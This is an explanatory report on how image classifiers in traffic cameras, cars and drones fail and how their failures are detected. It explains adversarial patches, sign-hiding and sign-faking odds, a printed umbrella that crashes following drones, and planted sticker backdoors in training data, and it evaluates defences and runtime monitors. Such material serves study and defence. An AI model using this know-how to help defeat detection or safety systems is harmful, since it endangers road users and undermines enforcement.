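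Testing at each site is the most direct way to find out whether a classifier works there. Some research datasets now imitate this by including test images from a city that is absent from the training images. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) describes one such dataset. To test an installed camera that detects drivers using phones, staff could drive past it 100 times holding a phone. If the camera caught them 90 times, its true detection rate would probably be between 83 and 94 percent. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small decline. A test done on a sunny afternoon would have to be repeated at night and in rain.

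Retraining on images from the site can bring large gains, as in Bengaluru, but each retrained network needs the same tests again, including in conditions the old one handled well. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types, and training on several types slightly reduced performance.

Since training runs differ by chance, a developer could also train several networks and keep the one that does best in fog or at night. This takes more computing time but needs no new training images. The comparison has to include every condition that matters at the site, because in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment the networks that did best on one kind of image damage were not reliably the best on another.

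## Can someone make a classifier fail on purpose?

Yes, most easily if they have a copy of the network. Researchers have printed patterns that hide people and cars from detectors, keep a stop sign off a car's display, and draw a drone toward them until it crashes. They had much less success against products whose networks they could not inspect. When one team tried published attacks on four ordinary cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect.

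An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause a mistake. An attacker can calculate where a classifier's weak points are, whereas fog or a new camera angle hits them only by chance.

### Why tiny changes can flip an answer

To decide which way to shift each weight, the training program calculates the gradient, a list of how steeply the penalty rises or falls with each one. The same calculation works for the pixels of a picture, so an attacker can leave the weights alone and change the picture in whatever direction raises the penalty. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, describe this as a search for the most harmful change $\delta$ within a size limit $\epsilon$:

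$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

A simple phone classifier shows why a small $\epsilon$ can be enough. Suppose it has no layers and only multiplies each of 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, then adds up the results. The total is the raw number for "phone" minus the raw number for "no phone". For one photograph the total is 2, which gives "phone" a score of 0.88.

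An attacker now darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0005, but 10,000 of them lower it by 5, from 2 to −3. The score for "phone" drops from 0.88 to 0.05. A person would hardly notice the difference between the two pictures.

If each pixel had instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would have canceled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.05. A classifier can therefore remain accurate under ordinary noise and still fail under a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

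Real networks behave almost linearly only over small changes to the input, so attack programs take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

A sticker can change only a few pixels, but it can change them a lot. In the same example, a sticker that covers 240 of the 10,000 pixels and shifts each by 0.5 in the harmful direction lowers the total by 6, which is also enough to flip the answer.

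### From the image file to the street

Few attackers can edit the images inside a police camera, so most have to change the scene in front of it, usually with a printed pattern called an adversarial patch. Printing alters the pattern's colors, and the camera sees it from different distances and angles and in different light. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the first printed attacks lost much of their effect for these reasons. Later designers used software to measure each pattern's average effect over many simulated views, and limited the patterns to colors that a printer can reproduce.

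Even these patterns depend on distance, lighting and viewing angle. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues printed 30 patches meant to hide people from a detector and filmed them with a phone. As the camera moved back to nine meters, the detector's average precision for people rose from 60 to 85 percent. The patches were also less effective in brighter light. Detectors with defenses performed worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

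An attacker who doesn't have the target network can build the pattern against a different one and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer, and it is unreliable. Du and colleagues report that patches that hid people from the detector YOLOv2 did not work well on its successor, YOLOv3. Newer methods are designed to transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that lowered the accuracy of seven detectors. Accuracy was extremely low when the target had the same design as the network used to build the patch.

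### Published attacks on four ordinary cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether sticker designs from three earlier papers could hide signs from these cars. The team used four 2023 or 2024 models from large brands, and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which car gave which result.

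Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized 25-mile-per-hour speed limit signs. One car recognized both, so there were five pairs of car and sign. The team built each of the three attacks against two research networks, which made 30 combinations of pair, attack and network. They tested each combination three times in a rooftop parking lot on sunny afternoons.

| Attack first published in | Success on unfamiliar research networks, original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
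|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average or total | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. That car still recognized the speed limit sign under every attack. The attack with the best published record failed in every test, although its paper had reported success against one commercial car.

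Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers' descriptions because none of the original teams had released its code. Errors in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain the failures, since they did about as well as the originals or better against the networks used in the original papers.

### Hiding takes every moment, faking takes one

Part of the explanation may be that the cars store signs in memory. To test this, the team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

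With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ independent moments and the attack works with probability $p$ at each,

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

An attack with a 90 percent chance of working at each of 20 moments hides a sign in about 12 percent of passes. An attack with a 10 percent chance at each moment fakes a sign in about 88 percent of passes.

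In practice, the moments are not independent, because a pattern that fools the camera in one frame will often fool it in the next. This makes hiding easier and faking harder than the formulas predict. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, hiding would work in 90 percent of passes and faking in 10 percent.

The attacks might work somewhat better at normal driving speeds. The test cars drove at 5 miles per hour, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters. At 30 miles per hour, they would have taken less than four seconds and had fewer chances to detect the sign.

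Wang and colleagues also tested printed attacks outdoors on research networks and calculated how a memory would change the results. The 2019 attack hid a stop sign from the network it was built against in 87 percent of frames, but with a memory it would succeed in only 45 percent of passes. The 2019 paper's method for faking a sign would succeed in 88 percent. On networks the attacks were not built against, hiding would succeed in 12 percent of passes and faking in 64 percent.

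Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, and the car fooled by the two successful attacks had memory. The attacks probably also transferred poorly to the cars' networks, which the researchers could not examine.

The team did not try to fake signs on the cars, so the prediction that faking is easier rests on the calculation. It is consistent with an earlier result described in *SwitchPatch* (2025), in which researchers fooled driver-assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye with phantom objects that appeared for a split second.

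A manufacturer could make faking harder by requiring the car to detect a sign at three separate moments before storing it. In the example with 20 moments, the success rate of the weak faking attack would then fall from 88 percent of passes to 32 percent. But the success rate of the hiding attack would rise from 12 percent to 68 percent, because the car would ignore a sign it detected only once or twice.

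The same reasoning applies to fixed cameras. To get past a live face recognition camera, a person has to avoid a match for as long as they are in view. A roadside camera that detects drivers using phones may take only one or two pictures of each car, so an attack on it would have to work only once or twice.

### Patches seen from the air

A car's owner could also try to hide it from a drone or satellite. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares a patch on the roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. Woo and Lee ran the simulations themselves and took the outdoor results from Du and colleagues, who had filmed real cars from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone 60 meters up.

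| | Patch on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: average fall in the detector's score | 73% | 86% |
| Simulation: mean average precision (56% with no patch) | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Outdoors: fall in score, gray car | 75% | 57% |
| Outdoors: fall in score, white car | 72% | 25% |

The strips lowered the score more in simulation, but the roof patch did better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better there because it moves with the car and stays in view, while strips on the ground work only if they are in the right position relative to the car. The outdoor comparison covers just two parked cars in sunlight. Even in simulation, the roof patch was slightly better than the strips at lowering mean average precision, which measures how well the detector finds cars.

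Lowering a car's score doesn't always hide it from the detector. In a parking lot filmed from the drone, the white car with a roof patch kept about 75 percent of its usual score. If it normally scored 0.9, it would still score 0.67, above a detection threshold of 0.5. On the side street, it kept only about 29 percent, so the detector would miss it.

These tests also favored the attacker, because Du and colleagues had a complete copy of the detector and designed each patch using pictures of the test site.

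### A printed umbrella and three drones

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and flies to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone moves closer, because a smaller box normally means the person is moving farther away.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (*FlyTrap*, 2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make a drone's tracking network draw its box around only a small part of the umbrella. They first tested the patterns against networks they had copies of, moving the drone by hand for safety. The attack brought the drone within six meters in nearly every trial, and with the two most advanced patterns the drone always came close enough to hit.

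The team then tried the umbrellas on three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, with ten flights for each. Only one pattern worked. A DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 meters away, came within nine meters on six flights and within six meters on three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which are lighter and normally follow at about two meters, crashed on six and eight flights respectively. With so few flights, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

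This attack doesn't need jamming or false satellite signals, which a later section covers. Xie and colleagues point out that the attack could help a criminal bring down a police drone, or help someone catch a drone that is stalking them. They reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker with access to the training images can cause errors before the camera is installed. This is called poisoning. The crudest kind adds wrong labels and makes the network less accurate overall, which a test may reveal.

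A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures to the training data that show drivers holding phones, all labelled "no phone" and with the same sticker on the windscreen. The network can lower its penalty by learning that the sticker means "no phone". This is the shortcut learning described in the previous section, except that someone planted the shortcut.

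The network works normally when the sticker is absent, so a test on clean pictures will not reveal the problem. If the developer sets aside a random part of the poisoned collection for testing, the test will count the network's wrong answers on pictures with the sticker as correct, because those pictures are mislabeled in the same way. A buyer who runs a separate test at the roadside won't find the trigger either, unless a test car happens to carry the sticker.

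Developers who download public photographs, hire outside labelers or start from someone else's pretrained network have to trust everyone who handled the data. Recording where each image and label came from makes it easier to remove a bad batch later, but the developer then has to retrain the network.

### Covered plates and other simple tricks

A driver can avoid a plate reader without knowing anything about neural networks, by covering the plate or letting it get dirty. If the driver copies another car's plate instead, the reader works correctly but the wrong person gets the fine or police stop.

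Covering the right part of an object can be a very effective attack. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues placed plain black squares over pictures of German traffic signs. A square near the edge caused about 3 percent of errors, while one over the center, where the digits or symbol are, caused 50 to 59 percent. In Woo and Lee's simulation, a roof patch with a random pattern cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 20 percent. The calculated pattern cut it to 6 percent, so most of the drop came from having any patch on the roof.

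A person can easily recognize a covered plate or sign, and police can stop a driver for it. An adversarial pattern may attract less attention. Xie and colleagues printed one on an umbrella, and only about 6 percent of the 200 Americans they surveyed found it suspicious.

Researchers carried out all the patch and umbrella attacks described here, so these studies can't show how often criminals use such methods. Real cases would be hard to count, because an attack that hides something produces no alert and later looks like any other missed target. Simple tricks are probably more common, since they are cheap and work on any brand of camera.

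### How well do defences work?

Many defences look for the patch and erase it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of these against 94 kinds of patch on 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 31 percent. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent on average and to 56 percent in the worst case. PAD did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for live video. With printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

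These results apply only when the attacker ignores the defence. An attacker who knows about it can design a pattern that gets past it, and Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks substantially weakened many of the defences. A later section covers systems that flag a suspicious picture without trying to repair it.

Adversarial training changes the network itself. In each round of training, the program first looks for a harmful change to the picture and then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to give the right answer anyway:

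$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Li and colleagues trained a person detector with a mixture of small, strong patches and faint changes across the whole picture. They then tested it against a patch and two kinds of patterned clothing, all designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The table shows average precision.

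| Detector | No attack | Patch | Clothing, first pattern | Clothing, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With NAPGuard, which finds and removes patches | 96% | 47% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95% | 78% | 60% | 56% |

NAPGuard was one of the best defences in the other comparison, where it raised the average precision of the same type of detector from 46 to 86 percent. The two comparisons used different test pictures and attacks, but the gap suggests how much less effective a defence can become once attackers know about it.

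Adversarial training lowered precision on unaltered pictures by less than one percentage point, but how well it protects a detector depends heavily on which attacks the training covers. When Li and colleagues trained with square patches alone, the detector scored only 35 percent against the patch and less than 2 percent against the clothing. Their full method worked unevenly on other detector designs, one of which still scored only 17 percent against the first clothing pattern. They ran most of these tests on a computer, with only four videos of people wearing the real clothes.

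Certified defences offer the strongest guarantee, because they can prove that no patch up to a given size will change the classifier's answer for a particular picture. One method, PatchCleanser, runs the classifier on copies of the picture with one or two black squares covering parts of it. It chooses the squares' positions so that at least one square would completely hide any patch up to that size. With 36 positions, that makes 666 copies. If the classifier is right on all 666 copies of the clean picture, the proof holds.

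The proof works because one of the squares always covers the attacker's patch. With that square in place, the classifier gives the right answer wherever the second square goes. If the classifier gives a wrong answer under a different first square, adding the square that covers the patch changes the answer back to the right one.

On traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that this method could certify only 4.8 percent of test pictures with a normally trained ResNet-50. A square large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits on a speed limit sign. After they trained the network on pictures with squares over them, the certified share rose to 60.0 percent. Accuracy on clean pictures was 93.7 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for an ordinary network with no defence.

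The 60 percent is the guaranteed minimum accuracy against any single patch covering up to 2.4 percent of the picture. The defended network was right 85.7 percent of the time against the patches the team made, and an ordinary undefended network was right 76.6 percent of the time. The team built those patches to fool the network without its defence and added them to the pictures digitally.

Running the classifier 666 times per picture would mean about 20,000 runs a second for video at 30 frames a second. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of squares, so doubling the number of squares doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report up to 13.4 percent higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser on collections of general photographs.

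Certified defences are less developed for detectors, which have to find an unknown number of objects. Zheng and colleagues tested two against a single patch. These reached an average precision of about 70 percent, while the best defences without a guarantee reached more than 85 percent. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence for the networks that let drones follow people. A certified defence is guaranteed only against the number and size of patches that its designers assumed, so a larger sticker can still defeat it.

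## Can a classifier tell when it is wrong?

A low score can sometimes warn that a classifier's answer is wrong, and this works fairly well on images like those in its training data. In one test, the lowest-scoring tenth of answers contained 60 percent of the errors. But a classifier can also give a wrong answer a score near 1, and this happens more often when images differ from those in training. Engineers therefore add separate monitors, but the ones researchers have tested miss many errors, reject many correct answers, or both.

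### Why a wrong answer can score 0.99

A formula called softmax turns a network's raw numbers into scores. It uses only the differences between those numbers, which is why a hairbrush could score 0.95 as a phone. With two categories, a difference of 5 gives the category with the higher number a score of 0.99.

The penalty $-\ln p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1, so training keeps widening the lead on images that the network already gets right. The network then tends to produce large leads on new images too, including some that it gets wrong.

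In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. On 1,000 photographs not used in training, the network's score for the category it chose averaged 0.98, but only 92 percent of its answers were correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) had reported that newer networks made fewer errors than older ones but that their scores were less trustworthy.

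### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers group a classifier's answers by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that are correct. In this invented example, a phone classifier has given 1,000 answers:

| Average score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 10 points |
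| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size. If group $b$ has $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, a share correct of $a_b$ and an average score of $c_b$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

For the table, this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the scores useful for finding mistakes. This classifier is right 78.5 percent of the time. If it gave every answer a score of 0.785, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to pick out the wrong answers.

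The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a constant that developers choose using labelled images. Dividing by 2 shrinks a lead of 2 to 1 and lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.73. The same category stays on top, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

A constant chosen on clear images may not suit other conditions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this correction on networks that classify images of the Earth's surface. Under heavy cloud, one network had a calibration error of 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after it. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports errors above 55 points for uncorrected networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Its method often brought the error below 15 points, which is still large.

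### Passing doubtful answers to a person

In selective classification, the system accepts answers that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. With phone-detection cameras, people usually check only the alerts. Under selective classification, a doubtful "no phone" would also reach a person, who may catch an offender the system missed.

Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 test photographs. The table shows how many errors remain as people take on more of the work.

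| Share passed to a person | Errors among those | Errors accepted | Error rate of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 10% | 425 | 283 | 3.1% |
| 20% | 610 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 665 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 700 | 8 | 0.2% |

The first 1,000 photographs contain 425 errors, or almost one in every two. Raising the share reviewed from 30 to 50 percent adds 2,000 photographs but only 35 errors, or one in 57. Even reviewing the first 10 percent would be a lot of work for a large camera network. In Queensland, a tenth of the cameras' assessments in 2024 would have been nearly eight times the number of alerts that people actually reviewed.

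If every wrong answer had scored lower than every right one, people would have needed to look at only 708 photographs. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied why real classifiers fall short of this ideal order. Temperature scaling improved calibration in their tests but hardly reduced the shortfall, because it leaves the order of the answers nearly unchanged. Averaging the scores of five separately trained networks helped most, though it takes about five times as much computing. The shortfall grew as they damaged the images more heavily, and it was larger when a cancer detector was given images from a different hospital.

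A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee. Gogulapati used labelled photographs to find thresholds at which, with 95 percent confidence, no more than 5 percent of accepted answers would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled photographs, the best such threshold accepted 85 percent of the test set. With 250, it accepted only 71 percent, because there was less evidence and the threshold had to be stricter. The guarantee applies only if later images come from the same source as the labelled ones, so a police force would have to label images from its own cameras, and do so again when conditions changed.

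### Do license plate readers give useful scores?

*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) compared 99 teams' license plate readers on distant, blurred plates from 3,000 vehicles. The winner read 82.1 percent of the plates correctly, but its average confidence was only 6.7 points higher for correct reads than for wrong ones. The sixth-placed reader got 79.5 percent right, with a confidence gap of 20.5 points.

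The gap in confidence between correct and wrong reads is a poor guide to how well a threshold would work, although Laroca and colleagues treat a larger gap as a sign of better calibration. If every correct read scored 0.99 and every wrong one 0.92, the gap would be only 7 points, yet a threshold of 0.95 would remove every error. A buyer needs to know how many errors remain when the system rejects, say, the least confident 10 percent of reads.

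A system can also send doubtful reads to a larger model instead of a person. The reader in *BLPR* (2026) does this if it finds fewer than six characters, or if any character's score is less than 15 percent of the highest character score on the plate. This can't help when the system fails to find the plate.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Many monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether an input looks unlike the training data, regardless of the classifier's answer. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the wrong goal, because a classifier can be right about unfamiliar images and wrong about familiar ones.

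In one example, a network classified 93.7 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and 80.4 percent after a program had doubled their brightness. Suppose a monitor perfectly separates 1,000 ordinary photographs from 1,000 brightened ones. It flags all the brightened ones, of which the network got 804 right and 196 wrong, and accepts all the ordinary ones, including 63 that the network got wrong. Even with perfect separation, four out of five of the monitor's warnings concern correct answers, and it misses about a quarter of the network's errors.

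Zimmermann and colleagues' study of missed people shows the same problem with a real detector. The researchers used three standard measures of unfamiliarity to reject suspicious photographs, but the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the rest rose by only about one percentage point. Most of the photographs in which the detector missed someone didn't look unusual.

### Distance from the training images

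Just before its final step, a network has reduced the picture to several hundred numbers, called features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the top score reflects little of this information. In a network with 768 features, the features can shift slightly in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on the top score. A wallet might therefore get the same score as a phone even though its features are unlike those of any phone in the training images.

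Their monitor, CANARY, looks for such cases in four steps:

1. It stores the features of training images that the network classified correctly.
2. It removes the 512 directions in which those features vary most, because they largely repeat what the score already shows.
3. For a new image, it measures how far the remaining part is from the 100th nearest stored image in the predicted category.
4. It converts this distance and the score to a common scale and combines them, using a weight chosen on ordinary images.

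Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks, using 77 sets of images for each. Most sets had artificial damage such as blur or fog, and two contained difficult natural photographs and artistic pictures of objects. On the study's main measure, CANARY did at least as well as the score alone in 382 of the 385 cases.

The improvements were small, however. CANARY raised the average AUC from 0.832 to 0.841 for one network and by less than 0.001 for another. AUC here is the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one. CANARY also can't catch an error when the image looks typical of the wrong category. If a wallet's features closely match a phone's, both the classifier and the monitor will fail.

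A cruder distance measure can make errors harder to detect. Gogulapati measured how far an image's features were from the average for its predicted category. Adding this distance to the confidence scores lowered the AUC from 0.924 to 0.881. With half the photographs passed to a person, 34 errors remained instead of 8. The tests used only undamaged photographs, so they don't show whether the distance would help in fog or darkness.

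*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports much larger gains from a monitor that analyzes patterns in several of a network's layers. The monitor's AUC was 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96 in three training runs that differed only in the random seed, and 0.50 is no better than guessing. Arunan also reports an AUC of 0.505 for the ordinary confidence score, while Gogulapati got 0.923 for it on the same photo collection with a different network. Such a low baseline suggests a problem with the comparison, so the reported advantage is weak evidence for the monitor.

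### A second network that predicts misses

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on examples of failure, whereas distance monitors learn what normal images look like. They ran YOLOv8 on tens of thousands of photographs and labelled each photograph "safe" if YOLOv8 had found every person in it and "unsafe" if it had missed anyone. The monitor converts YOLOv8's internal features into a list of 64 numbers, and does the same with a description of the photograph from DINO, the general-purpose image network. It learns to make the two lists similar for safe photographs and different for unsafe ones.

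The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 percent of safe photographs. In the photographs it accepted, YOLOv8 found 84.5 percent of the people, up from 64.3 percent without a monitor. The rate rose only because the monitor had rejected many of the photographs in which YOLOv8 missed someone, and another system or a person would have to deal with those.

On six collections of unusual images, the benefit was much smaller:

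| Images | People found, no monitor | People found in accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Average of all six unusual collections | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for both ordinary and unusual images, which contradicts its results. On sketches, two of the simple unfamiliarity measures did better than the trained monitor, at 32.7 and 34.1 percent.

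The 5 percent false alarm rate applies to ordinary photographs and could differ in bad weather. Even at that rate, a drone camera that takes 108,000 images an hour could produce up to 5,400 false warnings, though many would come from nearly identical frames. Running DINO on every image also takes time, and the researchers suggest checking only some frames.

Zimmermann and colleagues expect the two lists to differ when either network is given something new, which would trigger a warning. But both networks receive the same photograph, so if a person is invisible in the dark, DINO has no extra information. The researchers also warn that an attacker could design a pattern to fool both networks.

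### Checks for consistency over time

A monitor can use several frames of a video to detect a mistake. The plate reader in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tracks each plate across frames and discards reads that score below 0.4 or don't fit the Romanian plate format. Once it has at least three valid reads, it combines them in a vote weighted by confidence.

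If each read has a 10 percent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three reads will be wrong at most 2.8 percent of the time. If the same dirt causes the same mistake in every frame, the vote will still be wrong 10 percent of the time. Repeated errors like the misread 9 in Roseville could form a majority.

Other checks compare the parts of a single answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) tests whether the runway points a network located fit together geometrically. The check separated normal results from artificial errors that put the far end of the runway 184 meters from its true position. Smaller errors and errors that shifted all the points in a consistent way would be harder to detect.

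Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, used a driving simulator to test a monitor that checks a detector against a consistency rule. The rule required the detector to give any pedestrian within 30 meters a score above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. They ran 100 normal scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor gave a warning in 29 of those 31, or 93.5 percent.

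With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. More importantly, Yang and Wang defined a failure as breaking the rule that the monitor checks, so a high detection rate is unsurprising. The failures also varied in seriousness. In one run, a pedestrian's score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames as the person passed behind a mailbox, but the detector never lost them. In another, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames.

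The monitor gave no false warnings in the normal runs, so they probably occur in fewer than 3.6 percent of such runs. Yang and Wang don't report the number of false warnings in the difficult runs, where they would be more likely.

In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule covered only objects that the detector had classified as pedestrians, so it did not apply to the mislabelled ones. The researchers propose another rule, that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator records which objects are pedestrians, but on a real road the monitor would need to get that information from another source, such as a different sensor.

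### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into those that check the operating conditions, those that check the input, and those that check the values the network computes. The paper tests one of each on a detector that finds runways in landing-approach images, using 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

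The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach. The second compared the picture's brightness, color saturation and amount of detail with those of the training images. The third checked whether the detector's raw outputs were in the ranges typical of correct detections. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

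| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | |
| Flight conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Network's own numbers | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors, but they also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. Among accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. Only the monitor of the network's own numbers did clearly better than chance. The flight-conditions monitor is still useful because it keeps the detector from being used outside the conditions it was designed for.

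Dario and colleagues then damaged the images. With strong noise, the detector failed on 82 percent of them. The image-properties monitor caught all these errors, but only because it rejected every image. The monitor of the network's own numbers caught about one in 17, probably because the noise had disrupted those numbers. With medium "frosted" blur, the detector failed on 39 percent of images, and the image-properties monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors.

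The researchers conclude that these monitors reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems. They judged each image separately. A real landing system might briefly rely on its last good result, but successive images look alike, so rejections would often come in long runs.

### What should happen after a warning?

Yang and Wang describe three responses. The system can stop in a safe state, switch to a backup, or continue more cautiously, for example by slowing down and asking the driver to take over. A traffic camera can easily stop safely by withholding the fine, but a moving car has no such easy option, and false warnings could make it brake suddenly on a clear road.

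The warning also has to come early enough for the car to brake. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 30 meters in about 2.2 seconds. The glare in the simulation lasted about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at that speed would travel 20 meters. Waiting for several bad frames reduces false warnings but leaves less time to brake.

A backup is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the detector. Glare that affects the detector would also affect a second network using the same camera, but not radar. Yang and Wang consider a simple backup controller without AI more robust than a second AI model. A human backup has to be available and receive few enough warnings to check each one properly.

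Yang and Wang also recommend saving the images and the detector's output from each warning. Developers can use them to retrain the detector or to correct a rule that is too strict. Saving these images from a roadside camera would require an exception to rules such as Victoria's deadline for deleting rejected images.

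## What changes when the classifier steers a drone?

A traffic camera's wrong alert can sit in a queue until someone checks it, but if a drone's detector makes a similar mistake in flight, the drone may hit something before anyone has looked at the picture. Official records on Amazon's delivery drones include one clear failure to keep away from an obstacle, but no finding that a neural network caused a crash.

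### The control loop

A drone that steers itself repeats four steps:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, a satellite receiver and motion sensors collect data. Some drones also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. **Classification.** A detector turns each picture into a list of boxes, such as "person" or "vehicle".
3. **Planning.** Software compares the boxes with the planned route and picks a path.
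4. **Motion.** A controller changes the speed of the propellers.

When the drone moves, the camera's view changes and the loop starts again, perhaps 30 times a second, so each error can affect the next picture. If the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the drone may swerve toward a real wire. The attack with printed umbrellas described earlier relied on this loop, because each shrunken box brought the drone closer and no later step corrected the error.

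A missed obstacle produces no reaction at all, and the drone continues along its route. Whether anyone can step in depends on how far it flies in the meantime. At speed $v$, with a total delay $t$ before it reacts and a braking rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In this invented example, a drone's camera and software need 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking, and the drone brakes at 5 meters per second squared. If a remote operator has to give the command, the video takes another 0.3 seconds to arrive, the person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. The top speed in the table is that of Amazon's current drone, the MK30, about 67 miles per hour (30 meters per second), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

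| Speed | Stopping distance, automatic | Stopping distance, with operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.5 m | 13 m |
| 15 m/s | 25.5 m | 54 m |
| 30 m/s | 96 m | 153 m |

At 30 meters per second, the drone travels 57 meters during the operator's part of the delay. Faster software would hardly help, since halving the software's delay saves only 3 meters. Detecting the obstacle from farther away helps much more.

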